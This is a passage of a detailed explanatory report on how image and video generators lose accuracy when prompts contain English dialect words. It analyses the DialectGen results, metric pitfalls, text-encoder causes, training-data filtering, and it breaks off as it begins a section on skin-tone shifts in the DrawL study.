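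The newest image model in the check, gpt-image-1, dates from April 2025, and an automatic grader can become less accurate as image models improve. *EPIC* (2026) gives an example from GenEval, an older test that uses an object detector. GPT-5.5 reviewed 227 newer pictures that GenEval had marked as wrong and rated 190 of them correct. VQAScore works differently and may lose less accuracy, but anyone testing a new model should have people rate a sample again.

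### Why CLIPScore drops look smaller

Across the 36 results, the CLIPScore drop averages about a third of the VQAScore drop for the same pictures, ranging from about a quarter to two fifths. On short Indian English prompts, Stable Diffusion 1.5's CLIPScore fell 17 percent, from 29.44 to 24.38, while its VQAScore fell 42 percent.

This is because the two scores treat a partly wrong picture differently. A picture of a man selling bread still has a man and a market stall in it, so its CLIP embedding stays fairly close to that of "a man selling eggplant", and the cosine falls only a little. A VQA model is asked whether the picture shows a man selling eggplant, and the probability of "Yes" can fall almost to zero.

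Percentages make the difference look like one of severity because they are calculated as if the scale started at zero. Suppose, for illustration, that a useless picture got a CLIPScore of 15. The usable range would then run from 15 to 29.44, and a fall of 5.06 points would be 35 percent of it. A 10 percent drop in CLIPScore can therefore be a serious failure.

### Misreading the numbers

Performance drops measured with different metrics are not directly comparable. On the same prompts, Stable Diffusion 1.5 dropped 10 percent by CLIPScore and 27 percent by VQAScore, so a smaller drop on a different metric does not show that a model is fairer. The abstract of DialectGen also mixes metrics when it gives a range of 32.26 to 48.17 percent for current models. The lower figure is the VQAScore drop for FLUX.1 dev, and the upper one is the human-rated drop for Wan 2.1, a video model. By human ratings,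 FLUX.1 dev dropped 36.43 percent.

It is just as easy to confuse percentage points with relative percentages, particularly when authors write both with a percent sign. The same abstract reports that common repairs improve dialect performance by less than 7 percent, while the researchers' own method improves it by 34.4 percent. The first figure is in points and the second is relative to the starting score. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the best common repair gained 6.8 points, or 11.8 percent, and the new method gained 19.9 points, or 34.4 percent. The new method's gain is therefore about three times as large, not five times as the abstract's figures suggest. A repair can also make the gap look smaller by lowering the SAE score, so it is worth checking both scores.

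The published drops have no confidence intervals, so a reader cannot tell which differences between models or dialects might be due to chance. Zhou and colleagues do not state how many pictures they generated per prompt, or how well the raters agreed. Randomness in the pictures is the easier problem to fix. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) averages four pictures per prompt in its final evaluation, which halves this kind of noise compared with a single picture. The scorer probably adds little noise. *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation* reports random variation of no more than 0.3 points on a 100-point scale, with GPT-4o as the VQA model and 1,600 pictures.

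The choice of words probably matters much more, and generating more pictures does not reduce its effect. If a dialect has about 35 test words and the drop varies between words with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points (an invented but plausible figure), the standard error is 30 / √35, or about 5 points. The 95 percent interval would then extend about 10 points either side of the average, enough to cover the difference between Chicano and Indian English in the worked example.

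A tester can estimate the real interval by resampling, which means drawing 35 words at random from the 35, allowing repeats, and recalculating the drop with all the prompts for each word drawn. After a thousand or more repetitions, the middle 95 percent of the results gives the interval.

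## How large the gap is, by dialect and by model

Zhou and colleagues tested twelve image generators and five video generators. On short prompts, replacing one SAE word with its dialect equivalent lowered the image models' VQAScores by 19 to 33 percent, averaged over the five dialects. The table lists the percentage drop for seven of these models, oldest first.

| Model | Released | AAE | BrE | ChE | InE | SgE | Overall |
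| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DALL-E 2 | 2022 | 35.87 | 7.95 | 48.78 | 47.21 | 24.14 | 32.79 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2022 | 19.51 | 8.66 | 36.50 | 42.15 | 28.48 | 27.06 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 2023 | 23.37 | 7.95 | 41.22 | 38.74 | 22.17 | 26.69 |
| DALL-E 3 | 2023 | 18.97 | 3.58 | 41.95 | 31.90 | 25.56 | 24.39 |
| FLUX.1 dev | 2024 | 30.61 | 10.83 | 44.64 | 42.59 | 32.62 | 32.26 |
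| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2024 | 28.30 | 9.74 | 42.66 | 41.90 | 24.56 | 29.43 |
| gpt-image-1 | 2025 | 26.12 | 5.20 | 26.09 | 26.51 | 11.99 | 19.18 |

The row for DALL-E 3 shows the model without prompt rewriting, which reduced its overall drop to 18.25 percent.

When a score drops by 40 percent, the share of wrong pictures is probably higher than 40 percent, because a picture with the right setting and the wrong object often keeps part of its score. The two figures would match only if every wrong picture scored zero and every other picture scored as well as its SAE counterpart.

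### Differences between dialects

Averaged over the seven models in the table, the drops are largest for Chicano English (40 percent) and Indian English (39 percent), followed by African American English (26 percent), Singaporean English (24 percent) and British English (8 percent). This order broadly follows how often each dialect's words appear in the public data that Zhou and colleagues examined as a stand-in for the models' training data. No image model lost as much as 11 percent on British English.

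Some of these differences are too small to mean much. Each dialect is represented by only about 35 words, so a different choice of words could easily reverse the order of Indian and Chicano English, or of Singaporean English and AAE. Both orders also differ between models. For example, Stable Diffusion 1.5 lost more on Singaporean English than on AAE, while Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large lost more on AAE. But the 32-point difference between Chicano and British English is far larger than any plausible error from the choice of words, and it goes in the same direction for every model.

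The newest model, gpt-image-1, doesn't follow the usual order of dialects. Its performance drops by about 26 percent for each of African American English, Chicano English and Indian English. It did much better than earlier models on Chicano and Indian English, but not on African American English. A ranking of dialects based on older models may therefore not hold for newer ones.

### Short and detailed prompts

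The figures so far are for short prompts. With detailed prompts, the overall drop was 32 to 46 percent smaller for every image model. It fell from 29.43 to 19.54 percent for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, and from 19.18 to 10.97 percent for gpt-image-1. In human ratings, the drop for gpt-image-1 shrank even more, from 22.18 to 8.98 percent.

The extra words helped some dialects more than others. These are the average drops for the same seven models:

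| Dialect | Short prompts | Detailed prompts | Reduction in the drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAE | 26.1% | 13.8% | 47% |
| BrE | 7.7% | 6.1% | 21% |
| ChE | 40.3% | 20.6% | 49% |
| InE | 38.7% | 27.1% | 30% |
| SgE | 24.2% | 17.0% | 30% |

Zhou and colleagues attribute the improvement to context, which lets a model infer what an unfamiliar word means. Prompt length may also contribute, because a longer prompt asks for more things and a picture with one wrong object still matches more of it. If that were the only reason, the drop should shrink by a similar proportion for every dialect. It shrank by about half for AAE and ChE but by less than a third for the others, which suggests that context matters.

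Context may also help more with some kinds of words than with others. In "a little girl wearing a pair of stylish white kicks", the other words make it fairly clear that "kicks" are footwear. In "a large sotong in an aquarium with colorful coral", they suggest a sea creature, but not specifically a squid. Many AAE test words are like "kicks", ordinary SAE words with a second meaning. The dataset marks 64 of the first 100 AAE pairs as polysemous, even without counting "kicks". If Indian and Singaporean English have more words like "brinjal" and "sotong", which have no SAE meaning, that would help explain the smaller improvement, but nobody appears to have tested this.

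Indian English has the largest drop of the five dialects on detailed prompts, at 27 percent, even though it is level with Chicano English on short ones.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that short prompts resemble what casual users write and detailed prompts resemble what professionals write. They did not check this against real prompts, so it is unclear which set of figures is closer to everyday use.

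### Newer models

Newer versions of Stable Diffusion did not have smaller gaps, even though the model grew from about 1 billion to 8.1 billion parameters. The overall drop was 26.70 percent for version 1.4, released in August 2022, and 29.43 percent for version 3.5 Large, released in October 2024. The versions between them ranged from 26.69 to 29.01 percent. The increase is small enough that it could be due to chance. FLUX.1 dev, which has 12 billion parameters, had the largest drop of any open image model.

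In the two years between version 1.4 and 3.5 Large, the average score on SAE prompts rose from 78.8 to 86.2, while the average on dialect prompts rose only from 57.7 to 60.9. More than half of the dialect gain came from British English, whose score rose from 71.5 to 80.5. The score for AAE prompts barely changed, from 60.7 to 60.2, and the score for Chicano English prompts fell from 51.3 to 48.9.

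OpenAI's models did improve, with the overall drop shrinking from 32.79 percent for DALL-E 2 to 24.39 percent for DALL-E 3 and 19.18 percent for gpt-image-1. OpenAI does not publish enough about these models for outsiders to tell whether the image model itself learned the dialect words or a language model rephrased them before the prompt reached it.

AAE shows why a percentage drop should not be read on its own:

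| Model | SAE score | AAE score | Fall in points | Drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 77.41 | 62.31 | 15.10 | 19.51% |
| DALL-E 3 | 82.80 | 67.09 | 15.71 | 18.97% |
| gpt-image-1 | 88.62 | 65.47 | 23.15 | 26.12% |

Compared with Stable Diffusion 1.5, gpt-image-1 scored about 3 points higher on AAE prompts and 11 points higher on their SAE equivalents. The newer model gives people who write in AAE slightly better pictures, but its drop from SAE to AAE is larger. Comparing the models by the drop alone would therefore wrongly favor the older one for AAE speakers. Testers should report both the drop, which measures inequality between users, and the dialect score, which measures how well the model serves one group of them.

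For AAE, DALL-E 3 has the best figure of the three models on both measures, so moving to gpt-image-1 brought no improvement. The drop for Singaporean English more than halved between those two models, and the drop for Chicano English fell from 42 to 26 percent.

The test pairs may partly explain the lack of progress on AAE. Several of the published pairs are ambiguous, such as "a broken piece" for a broken gun. A more capable model may draw excellent broken pottery, which still scores badly as a gun. Improving the model would not raise the AAE score on such a pair, but it would raise the SAE score and widen the measured gap.

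### Several dialect words in one prompt

To test prompts with several dialect words, Zhou and colleagues wrote 100 new pairs in Indian English, each with two or three words that could be replaced. They scored three image models on the SAE prompt, on a version with one dialect word, and on a version with two or three.

| Result | DALL-E Mini | FLUX.1 dev | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
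| Score on the SAE prompt | 72.39 | 83.04 | 88.73 |
| Score with one dialect word | 48.65 | 54.81 | 56.21 |
| Drop with one dialect word | 32.79% | 34.00% | 36.65% |
| Score with two or three dialect words | 32.47 | 38.90 | 37.62 |
| Drop with two or three dialect words | 55.15% | 53.16% | 57.60% |

One figure in this table differs from the published one. Zhou and colleagues print a drop of 46.26 percent for FLUX.1 dev with two or three dialect words, but their scores give (83.04 − 38.90) / 83.04 = 53.16 percent. The other five percentages match the scores. The printed percentage may be right and 38.90 a misprint for about 44.6. FLUX.1 dev looks clearly more robust than the other two models if the drop is 46.26 percent, but close to them if it is 53.16 percent.

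With several dialect words, the pictures lost more than half of their score. Zhou and colleagues describe this as a "compositional impact", meaning that errors become more severe as dialect words accumulate. However, the drops are close to what we would expect if each dialect word reduced the score by the same proportion, without any special interaction between the words. With one dialect word, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large kept 63.35 percent of its SAE score. With two, it would keep 0.6335 × 0.6335, or about 40 percent, which is a drop of 60 percent. The actual drop was 58 percent. The same calculation predicts drops of 55 percent for DALL-E Mini and 56 percent for FLUX.1 dev, also close to the results. Some of the prompts had three dialect words, so if anything the additional words did slightly less damage than this rule predicts.

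The drops from replacing one word are smaller here than in the main dataset, where the same models lost 42 to 43 percent on short Indian English prompts. They are closer to the 31 to 32 percent for detailed prompts, probably because a sentence with two or three replaceable words has to be longer and so gives more context. The experiment covers only Indian English, one of the two dialects with the largest drops, so replacing several words could have a weaker effect in a dialect such as British English.

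In their grammar experiment, Zhou and colleagues also tested prompts that combined a dialect word with AAE grammar. These scored only 1 to 2 percentage points worse than prompts with the dialect word alone.

### Video models

The drops varied more among the five video models than among the image models. On short prompts, the overall drop ranged from 20.49 percent for Nvidia's Cosmos-1 to 47.33 percent for Alibaba's Wan 2.1, which lost 31 percent even on British English. This ranking is less reliable than the one for images because Zhou and colleagues reduced the video settings to save computing time. They ran Wan 2.1 for 12 denoising steps and CogVideoX for 10, compared with 30 to 50 for the other three models. These two had the largest drops, but they also averaged only 64 and 57 on SAE prompts, compared with 74 to 85 for the others, so their weak results may partly reflect the settings.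 Two of the published drops for CogVideoX are also wrong. The figures for Indian and Singaporean English, 26.10 and 27.44 percent, are identical to two in the Cosmos-1 row, while the underlying scores give 54.5 and 41.0 percent. The overall drop of 42.55 percent is correct.

### Reading the headline figures

The abstract by Zhou and colleagues gives drops of 32.26 to 48.17 percent. The lower figure is the VQAScore drop for FLUX.1 dev, and the higher is the human-rated drop for Wan 2.1. Thirteen of the 17 models had VQAScore drops below 32.26 percent, so these figures are not the range across all the models. Zhou and colleagues seem to have chosen these two as leading models for images and video. By VQAScore, FLUX.1 dev dropped 32.26 percent and Wan 2.1 dropped 47.33 percent. By human ratings, the drops were 36.43 and 48.17 percent. The abstract's figures are for short prompts. With detailed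 prompts, the two models' VQAScore drops were 21.25 and 31.94 percent.

The introduction to the same paper gives a maximum drop of 38.63 percent for open-weights image models, which anyone can download. That figure is the human-rated drop for DALL-E 2, which the paper lists as proprietary. The largest human-rated drop for an open image model is 36.43 percent, for FLUX.1 dev. DALL-E 2 also dates from 2022, so its result is a poor guide to the performance of the best current models.

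Across all twelve image models, one dialect word lowered human ratings by 22 to 39 percent on short prompts and by 9 to 25 percent on detailed ones. These ranges leave out the version of DALL-E 3 with prompt rewriting.

### What is unmeasured in current models

The newest image model in these results is gpt-image-1, which OpenAI released in April 2025. By May 2026, *Qwen-Image-Bench* was comparing 18 image models, nearly all of them newer, including GPT Image 2, FLUX 2 Max, Google's Nano Banana Pro and ByteDance's Seedream 5.0. In November, OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) announced two more models, GPT-Image-2.6 Flare and Sunburst, and reported that people were creating 4 billion images a week with its tools.

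No published test appears to show how well any of these newer models draws dialect words, so the size of their gap is unknown, as is whether AAE still lags behind. Zhou and colleagues tested no image models from Google or ByteDance, so there are no older results for either company.

The only later study of English dialects in image generation appears to be Kim and colleagues' August 2026 paper. They studied safety filtering and used Stable Diffusion 1.4, which was then four years old, so their paper does not fill this gap. They did not test commercial services such as DALL-E and Midjourney, whose safety mechanisms are proprietary.

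General benchmarks show how much the models differ on other hard prompts, but they cannot replace a dialect test. *GenOlympiad* (2026) tests skills such as following counterfactual instructions and keeping a scene physically consistent. Nano Banana Pro's strict score was 23.9, and FLUX.2 pro's was 6.3. GPT-Image-2.5's strict score rose from 14.9 to 33.0 when the language model GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts. A current service's dialect results could depend as heavily on the language model that processes prompts before they reach the image generator.

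The closest evidence on newer models comes from figurative language, where a model can also draw the wrong meaning of a word. Ma, Yang and Chen (2026), in *Presence Is Not Faithfulness*, gave 193 figurative prompts in four languages to Nano Banana Pro, GPT-Image-2, Grok Imagine, DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3. One prompt in their collection describes an island "shaped like a fat dragon standing up", which should produce an island and no dragon. GPT-5.5 scored each picture from 0 to 3 on how well it avoided showing the comparison as a real object. Only 33.6 percent of the pictures scored 3, and 57.9 percent scored 0 or 1.

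This suggests that drawing words too literally is still a common error, but it is weak evidence about dialect. The percentages combine all five models, two of which are old. The two tasks also require different knowledge, since interpreting "like a dragon" as a description of shape depends on how the sentence works, whereas drawing a "brinjal" depends on the meaning of a particular word. The overall scores also hardly separate the models, ranging from 77.38 for DALL-E 2 to 79.31 for Grok Imagine. A measure on which a model from 2022 scores within two points of the best current one may not be sensitive enough to detect progress.

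The earlier results also don't clearly predict how large the gap is now. The overall performance drop shrank with each OpenAI model tested, and current language models recognize many dialect words, so the gap may well have narrowed further. But Stable Diffusion made no progress in two years, and gpt-image-1 did worse on AAE than the model before it.

Measuring the gap in a current model would not be difficult, since the pairs are public and one picture per prompt comes to 4,200 pictures. However, Zhou and colleagues released the pairs in October 2025, so a newer model may have been trained on them. A tester should therefore add new dialect words and check whether the model does equally well on those.

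## Why one dialect word can spoil an image

A dialect word usually fails for one of two reasons. The model may not have learned the word at all, which seems to be why Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large does not draw red packets for the Singaporean English "ang pow". Or it may have learned a different meaning, which it draws instead, as DALL-E Mini does with the African American English "whip".

The problem starts in the text encoder. If a model draws eggplants for "eggplant" but not for "brinjal", its decoder can evidently draw eggplants, so the difference must come from the numbers the encoder gives it. Zhou and colleagues supported this by retraining only the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5. The model's images for dialect prompts then scored almost as well as those for Standard American English prompts had before the retraining.

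### Words the model has not learned

The encoder splits a rare word into fragments, but this alone does not stop the model from drawing it. In *Follow the Flow*, Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (2025) encoded a whole prompt, replaced the numbers for every token except one with those of blank padding, and had the model draw from the result. "Pelican", for example, is split into "pe", "lic" and "an", and "lic" alone produced a pelican, while "pe" and "an" did not. For 89 percent of the words and phrases they tested, at least one token was enough on its own to produce the thing described. When no token was enough, the full prompt usually failed to produce it too.

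This is probably what happens with "brinjal", though Kaplan and colleagues left rare words out of their prompts. None of the word's fragments means "eggplant". The decoder still receives usable numbers for "man" and "selling", so it can draw a convincing man at a market stall but show him selling something other than eggplants.

A text encoder can also learn a word only partly. *Diffusion Lens* (2024) generates pictures from the encoder's intermediate layers and reports that common things appear after a few layers, while uncommon ones take shape gradually and later. The encoder could therefore capture only part of a dialect word's meaning, so the image would have the right colour or category but the wrong object.

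### Words with a competing meaning

White and Cotterell (2022) argue in *Schrödinger's Bat* that CLIP represents a polysemous word as a mixture of its meanings. They added together the encodings of two different words and found that Stable Diffusion could draw both things in one picture. They also edited the encodings of polysemous words and changed which meanings appeared. On this account, the encoding of "whip" is mostly leather whip, with perhaps a trace of car. If hardly any training captions used "whip" to mean a car, the encoding gives the decoder almost no information for drawing one.

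A mixture of two meanings rarely produces a picture that shows both. *Un-Doubling Diffusion* (Kaskov, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) tested 171 words such as "palm" and "trunk" on eleven image models, with 50 pictures per word from each model. Of the pictures people could agree on, only about 5 percent were seen as showing more than one meaning. Models usually draw a single meaning, and for a dialect word that tends to be the SAE one.

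When a word has several meanings, a model may draw one other than the meaning a dictionary lists first. The models in this study often drew Batman for "bat" and the cartoon character Stitch for "stitch", probably because the web has many captioned pictures of both characters.

"Carnal", the Chicano English word for brother, falls between words the model doesn't know and words whose SAE meaning competes with the dialect meaning. Its SAE meaning, "bodily", doesn't name an object, so the model has nothing definite to draw in place of the brother.

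### Why surrounding words help

An encoder processes the prompt as a whole, so a word's numbers can depend on its neighbours. In "a man driving his whip", "driving" could in principle move "whip" closer to "car". But when Kaplan and colleagues examined 15,950 pairs of words and phrases from the same prompts, one took on visible content from the other in only 11 percent of them. In "a green dog", for example, the numbers for "dog" contained no green, so the decoder had to combine the two.

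This suggests that context often helps in a simpler way. The other words describe so much of the picture that the decoder has few options left, even if the dialect word contributes nothing. It is hard to say which effect matters more, because Kaplan and colleagues looked for extra objects and could have missed a change of meaning that didn't add any.

Context can also lead a model to depict the wrong meaning of a word. In the same study, "a pool by a table" produced a pool table, and "bats fly around a baseball stadium" produced baseball bats. The errors typically involved words with several meanings. A longer prompt may therefore help with "whip" if it mentions a garage but make an error more likely if it mentions a saddle.

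For some encoders, the position of the clue matters too. CLIP and Gemma process text from left to right, so a word's numbers reflect only what comes before it, while T5 uses the words on both sides. In "a man driving his whip", CLIP can use "driving" to interpret "whip". In "a whip with four shiny wheels", the clue comes after "whip" and can't change its numbers, although the decoder can still get the clue from the numbers for "wheels". Nobody appears to have compared the two orders for dialect words.

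### How often the words occur in training data

What an encoder learns depends on its training text. Zhou and colleagues counted dialect words in two public collections, LAION-2B (about two billion captioned pictures) and mC4 (web text in many languages). OpenAI has not released the training data for the CLIP encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.5, so the collections are only stand-ins for that data. But one of the two encoders in Stable Diffusion XL was trained on LAION data, and the encoder of the video model Wan 2.1 was trained on mC4.

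For dialect words with no SAE meaning, Zhou and colleagues calculated the Pairwise Dialect Share (PDS). If f(d) is the number of times the dialect word occurs in a collection and f(s) is the number for its SAE equivalent, then

PDS = f(d) / (f(s) + f(d)).

Suppose a small collection contains "eggplant" 970 times and "brinjal" 30 times. The PDS is 30 / (970 + 30) = 0.03.

A simple count would be misleading for a polysemous word, because nearly every "whip" in a collection may be a leather one. Zhou and colleagues therefore retrieved passages containing each of these words and labelled the meaning by hand. With D uses in the dialect sense and S in the SAE sense, the Dialect Sense Rate (DSR) is

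DSR = D / (D + S).

If 194 of 200 passages are about leather whips and 6 are about cars, the DSR is 6 / 200 = 0.03.

They averaged each measure over the relevant words in a dialect. The last column shows the drop for Stable Diffusion XL on short prompts.

| Dialect | PDS, LAION-2B | PDS, mC4 | DSR, LAION-2B | DSR, mC4 | Drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BrE | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 7.95% |
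| AAE | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 23.37% |
| SgE | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 22.17% |
| InE | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 38.74% |
| ChE | 0.01 | about 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 41.22% |

The mC4 share for Chicano English is inferred from Zhou and colleagues, who put the shares for Chicano and Indian English between 0.01 and 0.03 and say that every dialect has a lower share in mC4 than in LAION-2B.

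The value of 0.50 that they call balanced is not a realistic target, because it would require "brinjal" to be as common as "eggplant" in a collection drawn from the whole English-speaking web. The differences between dialects are more informative. Their conclusion from the zeros that polysemous Chicano and Indian English words "never" occur in their dialect sense is too strong, because 0.00 is rounded and could still represent one use in several hundred, and they do not state how many passages they labelled.

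The dialects with the smallest shares have the largest drops, and the two rankings differ only in the order of AAE and Singaporean English. Of the 120 ways to rank five dialects, five would match at least this well, so a match this close would occur by chance about 4 percent of the time. That is reasonable evidence of a link, but not of its cause. The dialects also differ in other ways, such as how many of their test words have more than one meaning, and five data points are too few to separate these influences.

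Wan 2.1's results were mixed. On short prompts, its drop was larger for Singaporean English (55 percent) than for Chicano English (44 percent), although the Singaporean words make up a larger share of mC4. On detailed prompts, Chicano English again had the largest drop, and the rankings matched as closely as they did for Stable Diffusion XL. The short-prompt result may be noise from the reduced video settings.

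A better test would compare the share and the drop for each word. That would give around 175 data points instead of five and show whether common words do better than rare ones within the same dialect.

### From rare words to wrong pictures

Research on other vocabulary makes a causal link more plausible. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted how often 4,029 concepts occurred in five collections of captioned pictures. They compared these counts with the performance of 10 CLIP models and 24 image generators, and found a relationship of the form

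performance = a + b log₁₀(count).

Each tenfold increase in examples therefore improves performance by the same amount, b, so going from 100 to 1,000 examples helps as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. Their main results for the image generators concern how attractive the pictures were, but they report similar trends for CLIPScore and human ratings of alignment.

The dialect figures roughly fit this rule. A share of 0.03 means the SAE word is used about 32 times as often as the dialect word. If each tenfold difference counts as one step, that is a gap of one and a half steps. The gap is about two steps for Chicano English, about one for AAE and Singaporean English, and only a fifth of a step for British English. For every dialect except British English, Stable Diffusion XL's performance drops by 20 to 26 percent per step. This is a rough calculation from averages, and rounding alone means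 the ratio for Chicano English could be anywhere from 66 to 199.

However, Udandarao and colleagues mainly studied rare things, such as the wormsnake, while brinjal is a rare word for a common thing. *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models* (Parashar, Lin and colleagues, 2024) is closer to the dialect problem because it compares different names for the same thing. In LAION's captions, for example, "ATM" is ten times as common as "cash machine". Replacing each name with its most common synonym raised the average accuracy of an open version of CLIP on eight image-recognition tests from 62.6 to 66.0 percent.

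Parashar and colleagues fixed some generated images by replacing a name in the prompt with a synonym. For "thorn apple", a flowering plant, DALL-E 3 added thorns to the flower and Stable Diffusion XL drew an apple with thorns. Both models drew the plant correctly when given its more common name, "datura". Both also gave a bird, the "bank swallow", the wrong colours until the prompt called it a "sand martin".

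Americans call this bird a "bank swallow", and the British call it a "sand martin". The British name worked better because it was more common in the captions, which suggests that frequency matters more than whether a word belongs to the standard variety. The image-generation evidence is a set of selected examples, though, so it does not show how often the substitution works.

### How data selection removes dialect text

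Dialect words are rare in training data partly because fewer people use them in writing, and partly because the companies and researchers who assemble the data remove some of them. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) examined C4, a large collection of English web text whose creators had discarded every page that contained a word from a list of banned terms. This filter removed 42 percent of the documents that a classifier identified as African American English and 32 percent of those it identified as Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2 percent for White-aligned English. Only 0.07 percent of the documents left in C4 were African American English.

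Newer filters show a similar tendency. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) found that 13 of the 16 automatic language, toxicity and quality filters they tested were more likely to remove African American English than white mainstream English. African American English made up at most 0.18 percent of documents in any collection they studied.

Even these small shares may be overestimates. Three native speakers checked texts that the classifier had labelled as African American English and found identifiable features of the dialect in fewer than half. Some of the texts were lists of search terms with artists' names such as Lil Wayne. In C4, about 12 percent of the documents labelled as African American English overlapped substantially with hip-hop lyrics. A language model could learn from lyrics that a whip is a car, but CLIP cannot learn from them what to associate with the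 word, because lyrics do not come with pictures.

Zhou and colleagues support their account of filtering with less direct evidence from *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022). Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the quality filter that OpenAI used for GPT-3, which favours web pages that resemble Wikipedia, books and popular online articles. They applied it to 910,000 articles from US high school newspapers. Articles from wealthier, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher, but the effects were modest. Where the share of adults with a degree was 17 percentage points higher, the average score was only 1 point higher.

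Gururangan and colleagues did not measure dialect, and school newspapers may contain little of it. Their results are still relevant because the filter's quality scores had little to do with accuracy. Reliable and unreliable news sites scored similarly. Opinion pieces that used words such as "I" or "you" scored about 5 points lower than those that didn't, a pattern that would lower the scores of conversational writing in any dialect.

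All of these studies concern collections of text, while CLIP learns from captioned pictures. Dataset builders commonly filter these by having an existing CLIP model score how well each caption matches its picture, then discarding the poor matches. *Who's in and who's out?* found that this removes more data related to non-Western regions, and that some groups already scarce in the data lose a larger share than common ones. Dialect words could be affected in the same way. If CLIP has not learned "brinjal", it will give a low score to a correct caption such as "fresh brinjal" under a photograph of eggplants. The filter may then discard the example that a new model needs to learn the word. No published test appears to measure how often this happens.

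### Why grammar costs so little

The table gives the full results of the grammar experiment, in which Zhou and colleagues converted 300 SAE prompts with the Multi-VALUE software. The scores are VQAScores, with the drop from SAE in brackets.

| Prompt | DALL-E Mini | FLUX.1 dev | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAE | 75.63 | 82.94 | 85.18 |
| AAE grammar | 74.72 (1.20%) | 82.40 (0.65%) | 83.91 (1.49%) |
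| AAE word | 51.92 (31.35%) | 61.88 (25.39%) | 65.37 (23.26%) |
| Both | 51.26 (32.22%) | 61.02 (26.43%) | 63.80 (25.10%) |

They suggest that grammar matters little because encoders like CLIP treat a sentence as a bag of words, the same weakness that limits CLIPScore. In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (2022), most models of this type scored near or below chance on a test of relations between objects. One proposed cause, described in *DisCoCLIP* (2025), is that word order and verbs often matter little in web captions, so a model can match captions to pictures without learning either.

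This weakness may not affect the part of CLIP that an image generator uses. *Text encoders bottleneck compositionality in contrastive vision-language models* (2023) attributes the weakness to the text encoder, but *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) argues that it arises when CLIP matches text with images, not in the text embeddings. An image generator takes the text encoder's output and skips the matching step. If the second paper is right, the decoder may receive information about word order that CLIP's matching fails to use.

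CLIP also cannot be the full explanation, because none of the three models in the grammar test relies on it alone. The main encoder in FLUX.1 dev is T5-XXL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large combines T5 with two CLIP-type encoders, and DALL-E Mini uses an encoder based on the language model BART. Language models may share some of CLIP's weakness, though. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) cites research in which shuffling the words reduced the performance of BERT, another language model, much less than expected.

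A simpler explanation is that the grammar changes, as in the folding-chair example, gave the models little to get wrong. A model that ignored grammar and a model that interpreted AAE perfectly would score about the same on such a pair. Telling them apart would require pairs in which the grammar changes what should be in the picture.

Some of the converted prompts may also not be real AAE. Of the four examples Zhou and colleagues give, only "There ain't no food on the table" has a widely documented feature of AAE, the double negative. "A fish big and fresh", like the "Mom brin rice" sentence, looks more like a software error. If many of the 300 prompts are like these two, the experiment shows that image generators can handle unusual grammar, but not how they handle the grammar AAE speakers use.

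### Whether a larger text encoder helps

A large language model trained on a lot of text might solve the vocabulary problem. It could learn from text alone that brinjal is a vegetable used like eggplant and give the two words similar numbers. The decoder could then draw brinjals correctly even if the word never appeared in its training captions.

The encoders tested so far have not achieved this. Wan 2.1 uses umT5-XXL, a multilingual encoder far larger than the CLIP encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.5, yet it had the largest overall drop of all 17 models. The reduced video settings may account for part of that drop. But FLUX.1 dev, which uses the similarly large T5-XXL, ran at normal settings and had the largest drop of the open image models. T5 was trained on C4, which contains very little African American English. Kaskov and colleagues also found no correlation between the size of a model's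 text encoder and how often the model drew two meanings of a word at once.

These results suggest that the amount of dialect in the training data matters more than the number of parameters. The encoder of Wan 2.1 was large enough to learn the words. When Zhou and colleagues retrained it on dialect prompts, the model's average dialect score rose by 23 points.

Newer image models use stronger language models than T5. Sana uses Gemma, Qwen-Image uses Qwen2.5-VL, and FLUX.2 dev uses a 24-billion-parameter model from Mistral. Zhou and colleagues tested none of these, so a modern language model may have learned enough dialect from text to narrow the gap. The method that Kaplan and colleagues used with "pelican" would help test this. A tester could encode "a man driving his whip" and generate a picture from the numbers for "whip" alone. A picture of a car would show that the encoder has learned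 the dialect meaning. A leather whip would point to a competing meaning, and a picture of nothing in particular would suggest that the encoder has not learned the word.

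## How dialect grammar changes the people depicted

Dialect grammar barely affects whether a model draws the right object, but it can affect which people appear in the picture. Alignment scores don't capture this change because a picture of any man matches the prompt "a man". Testers can detect it only by comparing the people in many pictures from SAE prompts with those in many pictures from dialect prompts.

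Williams and colleagues made this comparison in DrawL, published in May 2024. They tested only Stable Diffusion 1.4, an early open model, so their results may not hold for current models.

### The prompts

Williams and colleagues started with prompts that employees of an industry partner had typed while testing an internal image generator. Many contained no people, so the researchers rewrote those to include a person. "A never ending meeting" became "A person attending a meeting that won't ever end". They then wrote an AAE version of each prompt by hand, aiming to change or delete no more than two words, which gave "A person attending a meeting that won't never end". The lead author, a native speaker of both dialects, edited every prompt.

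This produced 607 pairs covering nine grammatical constructions. Each pair had three versions, about a man, a woman and a person, which made 1,821 pairs. The experiment used four pictures per prompt, or 14,568 in total. The prompts did not specify the people's race or skin tone. Williams and colleagues expected the AAE prompts to produce people with darker skin, because AAE speakers are probably darker-skinned on average than speakers of the mainstream variety.

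### Measuring a shift in skin tone

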